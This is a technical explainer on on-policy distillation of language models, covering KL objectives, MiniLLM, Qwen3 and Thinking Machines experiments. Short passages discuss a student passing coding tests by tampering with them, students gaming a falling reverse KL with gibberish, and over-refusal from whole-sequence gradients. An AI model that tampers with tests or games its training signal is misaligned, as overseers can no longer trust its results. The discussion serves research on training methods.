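The arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The models saw four worked examples in the prompt and wrote out their reasoning, and a calculator did the sums. The teacher solved 27.1% of the problems. Students trained only on their own answers usually did better than students trained on a mixture of their own answers and fixed ones, even though the fixed answers were correct solutions from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. In a separate test, teacher and student were both 800-million-parameter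 models, and only the teacher had been fine-tuned on GSM8K. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5% of the problems and the student 14.4%. After distillation, the student solved more problems than the teacher, and on-policy training gave the largest gain.

No divergence won everywhere:

| Task | Best divergence |
|---|---|
| Summarisation, sampling at random | Reverse KL and JSD(0.9) |
| Summarisation, always taking the most probable token | Little difference |
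| Translation, first runs | Reverse KL, with JSD(0.9) level for the smallest student |
| Translation, later runs over three random seeds | JSD(0.1) |
| Arithmetic | Reverse KL for the two larger students, with forward KL also strong |

The translation result moved almost from one end of the range to the other between two sets of runs. The first set used a teacher temperature of 0.1, which puts nearly all the probability on the teacher's most likely token, and the second used 1. The teacher's settings may therefore matter as much as the task. The advantage of student text was much more consistent.

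Agarwal and colleagues also measured how the choice of divergence affects variety. They sampled several summaries of the same article and computed Self-BLEU, the overlap among them, where 100 means they are all identical. The summaries became more alike as the divergence changed from forward KL through JSD to reverse KL. The summaries also improved in quality, mainly when the student sampled at its normal temperature. The divergences scored about the same at lower temperatures, where the student rarely draws an unlikely token and reverse KL therefore has fewer bad draws to prevent.

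All of these students trained on their own text, so the loss of variety came from the divergence. Zucchet and Linderman's later experiments support this and also show that variety doesn't always change gradually with β. As the divergence moved towards reverse KL, entropy fell smoothly early in training, but in their toy model it fell abruptly once training had converged. A developer who picks β from a short run could therefore get a much less varied model from a long one.

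In a broader test, Agarwal and colleagues distilled an instruction-tuned T5 teacher into a smaller student using FLAN2021, a collection of many tasks written as instructions. They tested the student on two benchmarks that were not part of the training, MMLU (exam questions) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). On-policy training with reverse KL did best, and forward KL did much worse. They suggest that reverse KL helps the student concentrate on the main behaviour an instruction asks for. Of their distillation experiments, this one comes closest to testing a disposition, because following instructions is a tendency that applies across tasks. But both benchmarks measure accuracy, and none of the experiments measured refusals, caution or honesty.

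The answers were also short, with limits of 64 tokens for summaries, 80 for translations and 320 for arithmetic. Reasoning models now often write thousands of tokens, which leaves far more room for errors to compound.

### Combining the teacher with a reward

On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning both train on the student's own answers, so one set of answers can serve for both. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, point out that reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. They replaced that penalty with one for differing from the teacher. The student then maximises

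(1 − α) · reward − α · mismatch with the teacher

where α sets the balance, and α = 1 gives pure distillation.

They used this to train a 250-million-parameter student to write summaries that the source articles support. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether the article implies the summary, rather than from a person, which makes this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Raising α improved the overlap with human summaries but reduced the gain in factual consistency. At suitable settings the student improved on both measures, and its summaries were more consistent with the articles than those of its teacher, a model 12 times as large. It also kept a higher ROUGE-2 score than a student trained with the usual penalty for diverging from its initial model.

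The student learned factual consistency, a disposition in the sense used here, from a reward rather than from the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues added the reward because even large teachers write summaries that contradict their sources. The experiment shows that a developer can instil a trait through reward while the student learns a skill from a teacher, but that imitating the teacher conflicts with earning the reward when the teacher lacks the trait.

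Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, tried the combination on reasoning models, with a student of 1.5 billion parameters and a mathematics teacher of 7 billion. The reward was for a correct final answer. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before this stage | 51.4 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 51.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 54.6 |
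| On-policy distillation only | 56.1 |
| Both, with a fixed balance | 56.8 |
| Both, with the teacher's weight falling over time | 57.2 |

Most of the improvement came from distillation, and the reward added about a point. How the researchers combined the two mattered more. The runs in the table kept the teacher's token-by-token grades as a separate term in the loss. When Xu and colleagues instead summed those grades and included the total in the reward for the whole answer, training collapsed within the early steps.

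*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) drops the separate imitation loss and instead uses the teacher's preferences to set how strongly the reward affects each token. The paper reports better results than with reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation or a direct combination of the two, including when the teacher and student came from different model families.

In designs like these, the reward partly determines what the student learns from its teacher. In one version, Xu and colleagues switched off the teacher's grades for correct answers. Accuracy stayed about the same and the answers became shorter. But if a developer used that version for coding tasks and rewarded programs that pass their tests, a student that passed by tampering with the tests would get the full reward. The teacher's low probability for the tampering would not affect the student's training.

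## MiniLLM and the reverse-KL objective

GKD holds the student's answers fixed during each update, so it ignores how a token changes the text that comes after it. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, kept that effect by minimising reverse KL between whole answers. Write p(y) for the teacher's probability of producing the complete answer y to a prompt, and q(y) for the student's. The objective is

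reverse KL = Σ q(y) · log [ q(y) / p(y) ]

with the sum running over every possible answer. Nobody can compute that sum directly, but it is an average over the student's own answers, so sampling from the student gives an estimate of it.

Gu and colleagues argue for reverse KL because a large teacher can respond to an open-ended instruction in many more ways than a small student can represent. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so the student can concentrate on the answers it can manage. They accepted losing some rarer phrasings to get answers that are correct more often.

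### From the divergence to an update

Training needs the gradient of the objective, written ∇, which gives the change in the divergence when the student's weights change slightly. The derivation has four steps:

1. The weights affect q(y) both inside and outside the logarithm. The inside part contributes Σ q(y) · ∇ log q(y), which equals Σ ∇q(y). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.
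2. In the outside part, replace ∇q(y) with the equal quantity q(y) · ∇ log q(y). The sum is then an average over the student's answers of log [ q(y) / p(y) ] · ∇ log q(y).
3. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so both logarithms split into sums over tokens. Each token's gradient now has the log-ratios of all the tokens in the answer as its multiplier.
4. Log-ratios from earlier tokens drop out. They are already settled when the student draws the current token, and they multiply a gradient that averages zero, as in step 1.

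Training lowers the divergence, so the update goes against the gradient:

update = average over the student's answers of Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log q(yₜ)

rₜ = log [ p(yₜ) / q(yₜ) ]

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Here p(yₜ) and q(yₜ) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token t given its prefix, and T is the length of the answer. Gu and colleagues write Rₜ − 1 instead of Rₜ, which doesn't change the average gradient. Moving the student's parameters along ∇ log q(yₜ) makes token yₜ more likely, so a positive Rₜ raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

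### The log-ratio as a reward for each token

This is the standard form of a policy gradient in reinforcement learning, with rₜ as the reward for token t. The reward is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it gives a lower one. In the egg problem, suppose the student has written "14 × 6 =" and has three possible next tokens, one of which opens a bracket to split the multiplication into parts:

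| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0.40 | 0.01 | ln(0.025) = −3.69 |
| 84 | 0.30 | 0.60 | ln(2) = +0.69 |
| ( | 0.30 | 0.39 | ln(1.3) = +0.26 |

The penalty for 74 is more than five times the size of the reward for 84, and it grows without limit as the teacher's probability for 74 approaches zero. If that probability were one in a million, the reward would be −12.9. The average reward in the table, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −1.19, which is the negative of the reverse KL at this prefix.

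Unlike an ordinary reward, this one changes as the student learns. Once the student gives 84 the same probability as the teacher, 0.6, the reward for 84 is zero. If the reward were log p(yₜ) alone, the student would do best by always writing the teacher's most probable answer. The − log q(yₜ) term rewards variety, which makes the teacher's own distribution the best solution.

Gu and colleagues connect the reverse-KL objective to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They treat the teacher's raw token scores as the long-run value of choosing each token and work out the reward those values imply. A student that maximises this reward plus the bonus for variety approximately minimises reverse KL.

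*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the log-ratio with rewards for correct final answers. A reward based only on the final answer gives every token in a correct answer the same positive value, whereas the log-ratio ignores correctness. If the correct answer is 84, and the student gives it a probability of 0.9 while the teacher gives it 0.6, the student gets a reward of −0.41 for a correct token. The paper's method sets the reward to zero wherever its sign conflicts with the correctness of the answer, and it beat standard on-policy distillation on six reasoning benchmarks. However, ignoring correctness can be useful for passing on a disposition. For example, a teacher's reluctance to guess then affects training even when the student's guess happens to be right.

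### Keeping MiniLLM stable

Training directly on Rₜ produced noisy updates, degenerate text and empty answers. Gu and colleagues added three devices to deal with this.

Single-step decomposition reduces the noise by splitting Rₜ into the immediate reward rₜ and the later rewards Rₜ₊₁. MiniLLM computes the exact average of the immediate reward over the whole vocabulary, so the student learns about 84 even when it draws 74. Only the later rewards still depend on which tokens the student draws.

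Teacher-mixed sampling deals with degenerate text. Small students sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, and the teacher gave the repetitions high probability. Gu and colleagues therefore drew each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. In the example, this lowers the chance of drawing 74 from 0.40 to 0.322. To correct for sampling from the mixture, they multiplied that token's contribution by 0.40 / 0.322, or about 1.24. An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for all earlier tokens, but that product is very noisy, so they used only the current token's ratio, which introduces some bias.

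Length normalisation prevents empty answers. The average reward at any prefix is the negative of a divergence, so it is never positive, and each extra token tends to lower the total. A student can therefore raise its total by stopping early. Dividing the later rewards by the number of tokens they cover removes most of this incentive.

The researchers tested each device by removing it while distilling a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters into one of 125 million. The scores are for ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human answers:

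| Version | Score on held-out instructions |
|---|---|
| All three devices | 24.6 |
| Without single-step decomposition | 23.7 |
| Without teacher-mixed sampling | 20.4 |
| Without length normalisation | 14.7 |

Reverse KL still fell during training without teacher-mixed sampling or length normalisation, but the students had learned to write repeated, short or meaningless strings to which the teacher assigned high probability. A falling reverse KL is therefore weak evidence that a student has learned what its developers wanted from the teacher.

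### The 2023 experiments

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers on about 12,500 human-written instructions and answers from the Dolly dataset. The teachers were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), OPT (13 billion) and LLaMA (13 billion). Seven students, from 120 million to 7 billion parameters, each learned from the teacher in their own model family. GPT-4 then rated each student's answers and a set of reference answers on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows each student's total score as a percentage of the reference total, on held-out Dolly instructions and on SelfInst, a separate set of 252 instructions.

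| Training | OPT 1.3B, Dolly | OPT 1.3B, SelfInst | LLaMA 7B, Dolly | LLaMA 7B, SelfInst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | 52.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 69.2 |
| Teacher's probabilities on human answers | 52.7 | 36.0 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | 51.0 | 36.6 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| MiniLLM | 60.7 | 47.0 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Teacher | 70.3 | 56.1 | 79.0 | 75.5 |

In these four columns, MiniLLM closed between 46% and 62% of the gap between plain fine-tuning and the teacher. The other two kinds of distillation hardly helped the OPT student. On another test set, MiniLLM had an advantage only when the reference answers were longer than five tokens. Gu and colleagues measured accumulated error in the smallest GPT-2 student using Arora and colleagues' method. The error kept growing with length under the older methods, but stopped growing after about 150 tokens under MiniLLM.

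They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration is closer to a disposition than to a skill. On a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the LLaMA teacher had a calibration error of 0.025. The MiniLLM student's was 0.099, compared with 0.191 for the student trained on the teacher's probabilities over human text and 0.243 for the one trained on the teacher's answers. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the MiniLLM student was again closest to its teacher. But it was also more accurate than the other students, and its training differed in both the source of the text and the direction of the KL, so the result doesn't show which of these improved its calibration.

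Gu and colleagues reported that MiniLLM lost almost no diversity. In its answers, 99.0% of the four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 99.5% after plain fine-tuning. However, that measure can't detect whether a student gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, and Zucchet and Linderman later found that reverse KL narrows a student's output.

### Dropping the later rewards

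Most current implementations use rₜ in place of Rₜ, so they credit each token only with its own reward. This keeps only the immediate part of MiniLLM's decomposition. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the consequences.

The simpler update is biased, because on average it differs from the whole-sequence update by

Σₜ (rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) · ∇ log q(yₜ)

An early choice can therefore go uncorrected. For example, if teacher and student both start a problem with method A half the time, the reward for that choice is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, even if the student always goes wrong afterwards. Song and Zheng describe a constructed case in which the per-token gradient does not correct an early decision, although the whole-sequence gradient would change it. However, Strauss and colleagues found that the whole-sequence gradient can make a student refuse far too often.

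Both objectives lead to the same result if the student can match the teacher at every prefix, so the difference matters mainly for students that can't. It also matters when a student has several teachers. Di and colleagues show that the best compromise between teachers over whole answers weights each token by all the ways the answer could continue. Token-by-token matching leaves out this weighting.

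In return, the per-token update is less noisy. Suppose each reward is at most B in size and each token's gradient at most C. For an answer of T tokens, the per-token update adds up T terms of at most B · C each, so its variance is at most T² · B² · C². The whole-sequence update multiplies each of the T gradients by a sum of up to T rewards, so its bound grows with T⁴. Increasing the answer length from 100 tokens to 10,000 raises the first bound by a factor of 10,000 and the second by a factor of 100 million. These are worst cases, and the actual noise may grow much more slowly.

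Fu and colleagues compared the two updates in a toy experiment by discounting later rewards. A reward that comes n tokens later counts γⁿ times as much, so γ = 0 gives the per-token update and γ = 1 gives the whole-sequence update. A network with about 4,000 parameters learned from two teachers to move a point along a line to one of two targets. With γ = 0, it consistently moved towards the right target in all three runs, but with γ = 1 it often drifted away and settled elsewhere.

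*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports a different result from a much larger experiment, which distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one. Whole-sequence updates lowered the whole-sequence divergence faster than per-token updates did, especially with techniques to reduce variance. Better estimation can therefore reduce the noise. But the comparison tracked divergence, which in MiniLLM fell even as the students learned to write gibberish. A compromise between per-token and whole-sequence updates may work best. Song and Zheng describe a method called γOPD in which full credit for later tokens led to very large gradients and a rapid loss of variety, while an intermediate discount did better.

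### Three ways to score a prefix

Developers who use the per-token objective still have to choose how much of the teacher's distribution to compare at each prefix. Three forms are in use:

full vocabulary: Σ q(v) · log [ q(v) / p(v) ], over every token v

top-k: Σ q̄(v) · log [ q̄(v) / p̄(v) ], over a set of k likely tokens

sampled token: log [ q(y) / p(y) ], for the one token y that the student wrote

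In the top-k form, q̄ and p̄ are the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that each model's probabilities add up to 1 within the set. *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (Patiño, Rasul and colleagues, 2026) describes what the full-vocabulary form requires for Qwen models, which have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. The table extends its example of a 1,000-token answer to the other two forms.

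| Form | Teacher log-probabilities to store | Biased at a given prefix? | Noise from the choice of token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 150 million | No | None |
| Top-k, with k = 20 | 20,000 | Yes | None |
| Sampled token | 1,000 | No | High |

At two bytes per number, the full-vocabulary form takes about 300 megabytes for one short answer. The sampled-token update is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for the divergence at a fixed prefix, but it is generally biased for the divergence between whole answers, as Zhang (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*.

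With the sampled-token form, the program has to treat the log-ratio as a fixed reward and differentiate only log q(y). If it differentiates the log-ratio itself, the teacher's term disappears because it doesn't depend on the student's weights. The remaining gradient averages to zero, so the student learns nothing from the teacher.

In the arithmetic example, the noise comes from which token the student happens to draw. When a step is applied directly to the student's token scores, the full-vocabulary update always raises the score for 84 by 0.56. The sampled-token update raises it by 1.11 if the student draws 74, raises it by 0.49 if the student draws 84, and lowers it by 0.08 if the student draws the bracket. These changes also average 0.56, but a single draw can be far from that average. A top-2 update that compares only 74 and 84 avoids this noise but teaches the student nothing about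 the bracket.

*KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise by subtracting the average reward at each prefix. In the example, the rewards of −3.69, +0.69 and +0.26 become −2.50, +1.88 and +1.45. The average update stays the same because the subtracted number doesn't depend on which token the student drew. The total variance of the three scores falls by about 30%. In the paper's experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, versions of this method cut gradient variance by 45% to 74%.

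They compared the forms by distilling fine-tuned models back into their own base models, which had learned from general text but had no later fine-tuning. The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 20.6 | 28.4 | 20.2 |
| Sampled token | 29.8 | 42.9 | 29.9 |
| Top-k, with k = 20 | 30.2 | 42.8 | 29.5 |
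| Full vocabulary | 33.0 | 45.1 | 31.8 |
| Sampled token, minus the average reward | 33.1 | 45.4 | 32.9 |

The last method matched or beat the full-vocabulary form and took up to 57.7% less time per step. Noise seems to explain most of the gap between the sampled-token and full-vocabulary forms on these tasks, because removing much of the noise closed the gap without giving the student more of the teacher's distribution to match.

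Evidence on the top-k form is mixed. Oh and colleagues used the student's 20 most likely tokens and found almost no gain over the sampled-token form. *REVO* (2026) also found no gain. Fu and colleagues used the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and raised the average mathematics score from 36.4 to 41.7. However, they raised the sampled-token form's score to 40.7 just by ignoring special tokens that the two models handle differently. Their top-k runs, unlike their sampled-token runs, also avoided sampling very unlikely tokens. The teacher's list may be the better choice, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

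### How often the teacher scores a rare behaviour

Many of the behaviours that developers most want to remove are rare. Suppose a student opens its reply to a certain kind of harmful request with "Sure" once in 1,000 rollouts, and its teacher does so once in 100,000. With sampled-token scoring, the teacher scores "Sure" only when the student writes it. The reward is then ln(0.00001 / 0.001), or about −4.6, but in the other 999 rollouts the reward for the opening is almost exactly zero. If training includes 1,000 rollouts on such requests, there is a 37% chance that the student never writes "Sure" and so never receives the penalty.

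Full-vocabulary scoring compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for "Sure" at the start of every reply. The average correction is the same, but it comes in small, steady steps instead of one large, unpredictable one. It is still slow because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability.

Full-vocabulary scoring also covers only the next token. The student produces "Sure" once in 1,000 rollouts, so the teacher rarely scores the text that follows it, however many probabilities it provides at each position. On-policy training can teach a student to stop after it has begun to comply, but only if the student begins to comply often enough during training. For a rare behaviour, that depends heavily on whether the developers include prompts that provoke it.

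## Qwen3 and Thinking Machines Lab: distillation in place of reinforcement learning

Alibaba's Qwen team put only the largest of its 2025 Qwen3 models through its full training programme, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes in four stages. The team fine-tuned these models on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Next it taught them to answer with or without written-out reasoning, and it finished with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task. Six smaller models, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, learned from the large ones by distillation instead.

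### Qwen3's small models

In the first, off-policy stage, the large models answered a set of prompts, sometimes reasoning first and sometimes not, and each student learned to reproduce the answers. This taught the student basic reasoning and how to switch between the two modes on command. In the on-policy stage, the student wrote its own answers in either mode, and training moved its token scores towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B by minimising a KL divergence. The Qwen3 Technical Report does not give the direction of the divergence.

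The team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning by taking the 8-billion-parameter student after its off-policy stage and training it further with each method separately, using only mathematics and coding prompts. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond consists of hard science questions. All scores are percentages.

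| Test | After off-policy stage | Plus reinforcement learning | Plus on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME'25 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| AIME'24, solved at least once in 64 attempts | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| AIME'25, solved at least once in 64 attempts | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
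| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. The Qwen team also takes the higher scores over 64 attempts as a sign that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let the student solve new problems. But the gain is only one problem out of 30 on each year's test, so the evidence is weak.

The 1,800 hours leave out the teacher's training, which included reinforcement learning. *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) reports GPU hours for both teacher training and distillation, for an agent that carries out science tasks in a simulated world. Training the teacher by reinforcement learning took about 1,169 GPU hours, and distilling it into a 1.7-billion-parameter student took 47. Distillation therefore saves the most compute when a developer already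 has the teacher or, like the Qwen team, wants several students from it.

The Qwen comparison covers only abilities, but the report also gives scores for following instructions, which is closer to a disposition. IFEval tests this with requests that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required opening. In reasoning mode, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 85.0%, the same as Qwen3-32B and slightly above Qwen3-235B at 83.4%. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 72.5% and the smallest 59.2%. These students had been through both stages, so their scores do not show how much the on-policy stage contributed.

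### The Thinking Machines training loop

Thinking Machines aimed to reproduce Qwen's result with a simple setup. It used sampled-token reverse KL and credited each token only with its own reward, because counting the rewards of later tokens had not improved results. In each training step, the student writes several answers to each prompt, and the program stores the student's log-probability for each token. The teacher then processes each answer once to compute its own log-probabilities for the same tokens. A policy-gradient update uses the teacher's log-probability minus the student's as each token's reward, as in MiniLLM.

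The training loop does not check whether an answer is correct. Many reinforcement learning programs already compute the same log-ratio to penalize drift from the starting model, so replacing that model with a teacher can take a single line of code. The teacher can also grade unfinished answers, because no reward depends on how an answer ends.

The post includes a graded answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because they melt. A small Qwen3 student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a version of Qwen3-235B, penalised the tokens that began misguided lines of reasoning by giving them low probabilities. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from what the student had already written. For the same reason, a student that has already reasoned its way towards a harmful action may get little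 or no penalty for the action itself.

Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because a low reverse KL always means that the teacher gives the student's behaviour a high probability. However, a low reverse KL doesn't guarantee sensible text, since some of MiniLLM's students lowered theirs by writing gibberish.

### From 60% to 70% on AIME'24

The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pre-trained. Thinking Machines first fine-tuned it on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts-3, a public set of reasoning problems with answers written by the model QwQ-32B. That brought its AIME'24 score to 60%. The student needs this fine-tuning first because reverse KL mostly strengthens tokens the student already gives some probability, while fine-tuning can introduce new ones. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%, using about 77,000 prompts with four answers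 each.

Thinking Machines based its cost estimates on Qwen3-32B as the teacher but actually used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the student's base model, and according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* it was itself trained by distillation. The experiment therefore tests transfer between two models built from the same base model, not from a large model to a small one. Thinking Machines' *Distillation*, the documentation for its training code, reports higher scores: about 65% before on-policy distillation and 76.7% after 200 steps. The commands there now specify Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

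### Three ways to count the saving

Thinking Machines compared the compute used for those 150 steps with that needed for fine-tuning on more teacher-written answers. During fine-tuning, the score had risen linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending that line suggested that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts. The table gives compute in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

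| What the count includes | More fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers already exist | 15 | 1.7 | 9 times |
| The same, with the teacher's grading treated as free | 15 | 0.8 | 18 times |
| The teacher must first write the answers | 49 | 1.7 | 30 times |

Thinking Machines estimates an 18-fold reduction in GPU hours, since many GPUs can share the grading efficiently.

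All three figures leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. Including them reduces the saving to about 3.4 times if the teacher's answers already exist, and to about 4.4 times if the teacher has to generate them. The figures also depend on the extrapolation, because Thinking Machines did not train on 2 million prompts.

For reinforcement learning, the post quotes the Qwen team's result of 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours and assumes that this takes about as much compute as fine-tuning on 2 million prompts. Some press coverage has confused the Qwen team's results with those of Thinking Machines. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, wrote that the company's model reached 70% on AIME'24 in 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920. Both GPU-hour figures come from the Qwen team, whose distilled student scored 74.4%.

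### What a grade for every token adds

When a student writes a 1,000-token solution, a reward for the final answer gives at most one bit of information, because the answer is either right or wrong. If the student is right nine times out of ten, the average falls to 0.47 bits because the result is easier to predict. A teacher that grades each token gives 1,000 numbers for the same solution. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues more generally that reinforcement learning provides a roughly constant amount of information per answer, while the amount from token-by-token training grows with the answer's length. In one of its reinforcement learning runs, about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provided at most 320,000 bits.

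The grades also locate a mistake, such as the "74" in the egg problem, in a single attempt. With only a reward for the final answer, the student would need many more attempts to locate it.

Counting bits can understate the value of reinforcement learning, however. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay, argues that the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting every token has little to do with the outcome. As evidence, it notes that reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers, although fine-tuning supplies far more bits. A developer training dispositions may want those extra bits, because they also carry habits, such as hedging, that may not affect the final answer.

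Thinking Machines tested the efficiency of token-level grades with a teacher and student that differed only by a period of reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach its final AIME score, and distillation reached the same score in fewer than 10. Each step also took less compute, because distillation worked with shorter answers and smaller batches. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

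That figure leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. The company's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies that work, and a student can learn the final strategy without repeating the search. On-policy distillation can replace reinforcement learning for the student, but some model has to find the strategy first.

### Five thousand answers to one question

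Thinking Machines then repeated the distillation with a single prompt, a request for the limit of √x · (∛(x+1) − ∛(x−1)) as x approaches infinity. The student wrote 256 answers in each of 20 steps, or 5,120 in total. Its AIME'24 score came close to the teacher's.

The correct limit is 0, so a student rewarded only for its final answer could earn full reward by always writing 0. A student graded by a teacher also has to match the teacher's probabilities throughout its answer, and 5,120 different answers contain a great many prefixes on which to be graded. The post cites other work in which reinforcement learning on a single example also succeeded, so reusing a prompt is not unique to distillation. Still, the result suggests that a student can learn a general way of reasoning from very narrow training data, at least when it is this closely related to its teacher.

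### The company assistant

In the post's last main experiment, Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and also followed instructions well. It started from the finished Qwen3-8B, which follows instructions but had never seen the documents. It used questions about the documents to measure knowledge and IFEval to measure behaviour.

Training on the documents taught the model new facts but damaged its instruction following. To limit the damage, Thinking Machines mixed in ordinary chat data, which the original Qwen3-8B generated by answering prompts from a public dataset called Tulu 3. Using at least 30% chat data preserved most of the model's instruction following, but no proportion preserved all of it. Thinking Machines also tried LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but the model learned less about the company and still lost some of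 its instruction following.

Thinking Machines then used on-policy distillation to repair the model trained on 70% documents and 30% chat data. The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts came from Tulu 3, which contained no company documents. According to Thinking Machines, the IFEval score recovered within about 100 steps.

| Model | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
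| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the 70/30 model had lost on IFEval, and the model's knowledge score rose by five points. The teacher is unlikely to have supplied the missing facts, since it answered only 18% of the questions correctly. More likely, the student became better at using what it had already learned to answer questions. Thinking Machines describes the rise as positive transfer between chat skills and knowledge.

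Most of the protection, however, came before distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mix that included chat data from the earlier model kept the score at 79% instead of 45%. But this 70/30 model answered seven points fewer of the company questions than the model trained on documents alone. Distillation also recovered most of those points. The post reports no attempt to repair the model that had fallen to 45%, which would have been a harder test.

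Thinking Machines argues that further fine-tuning could not have made the same repair. Even training only on chat data lowered the IFEval score, and so did fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers. Thinking Machines proposes that this happens because any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities. Each update therefore moves the model a little, and the remaining answers then come from an earlier version of the model. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed and its grades pull the student back. But Thinking Machines did not fine-tune the 79% model on the teacher's chat answers, so the experiment doesn't show that student-written text was necessary for the repair.

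The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the teacher and student had been the same model shortly before. The student may have kept most of what it needed to follow instructions, in which case distillation only had to restore the behaviour. A student that had never had the behaviour would need to learn it from scratch.

### Is instruction following a disposition?

IFEval was the only measure of behaviour in the assistant experiment, and a model can fail it for shallow reasons. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on short factual answers and found that their IFEval scores fell by 45 points on average. The typical response shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend in lower case, one model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that does not require a written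 answer, barely changed. The models had mostly picked up a habit of answering briefly, which may be much easier to reverse than a change in honesty or in willingness to help with a crime.

Shi and colleagues also prevented most of the damage without any student-written text. Before training, each model answered 9,600 general instructions. During fine-tuning, the researchers used full-vocabulary forward KL to keep the model's probabilities on those saved answers close to the original ones. The average decline over five general benchmarks fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts as well as before. In a version that trained on sampled tokens, using the dataset's own answers instead of the model's raised the decline from 3.1 points to 7.5. A developer who saves text from the original model before fine-tuning may therefore be able to keep a behaviour, and may need on-policy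 distillation only if the damage has already happened.

### Repairing other models with an earlier version

Other developers have since used an earlier version of a model as its teacher. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) describes an e-commerce model whose developers chose this method because they had no access to the base model's original training data. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports using it to repair a model's ability to find answers in a passage, as measured by a test in several Indian languages. Training with a reward from a judge model cut the score from 50.4 to 17.7, and 20 steps of on-policy distillation from the earlier version brought it back to 47.1. The student had not become a copy of the teacher, since its answers stayed longer.

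*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) provides better evidence that distillation on some tasks can restore behaviour on others. Distillation recovered 81% of the performance lost on six benchmarks. The roughly 30,000 training prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, yet the student also recovered its ability to extract answers from text. Imitation learning theory does not guarantee this, because its bounds cover only prompts like those in training. This broad effect is also a drawback, because distillation changed behaviour that needed no repair.

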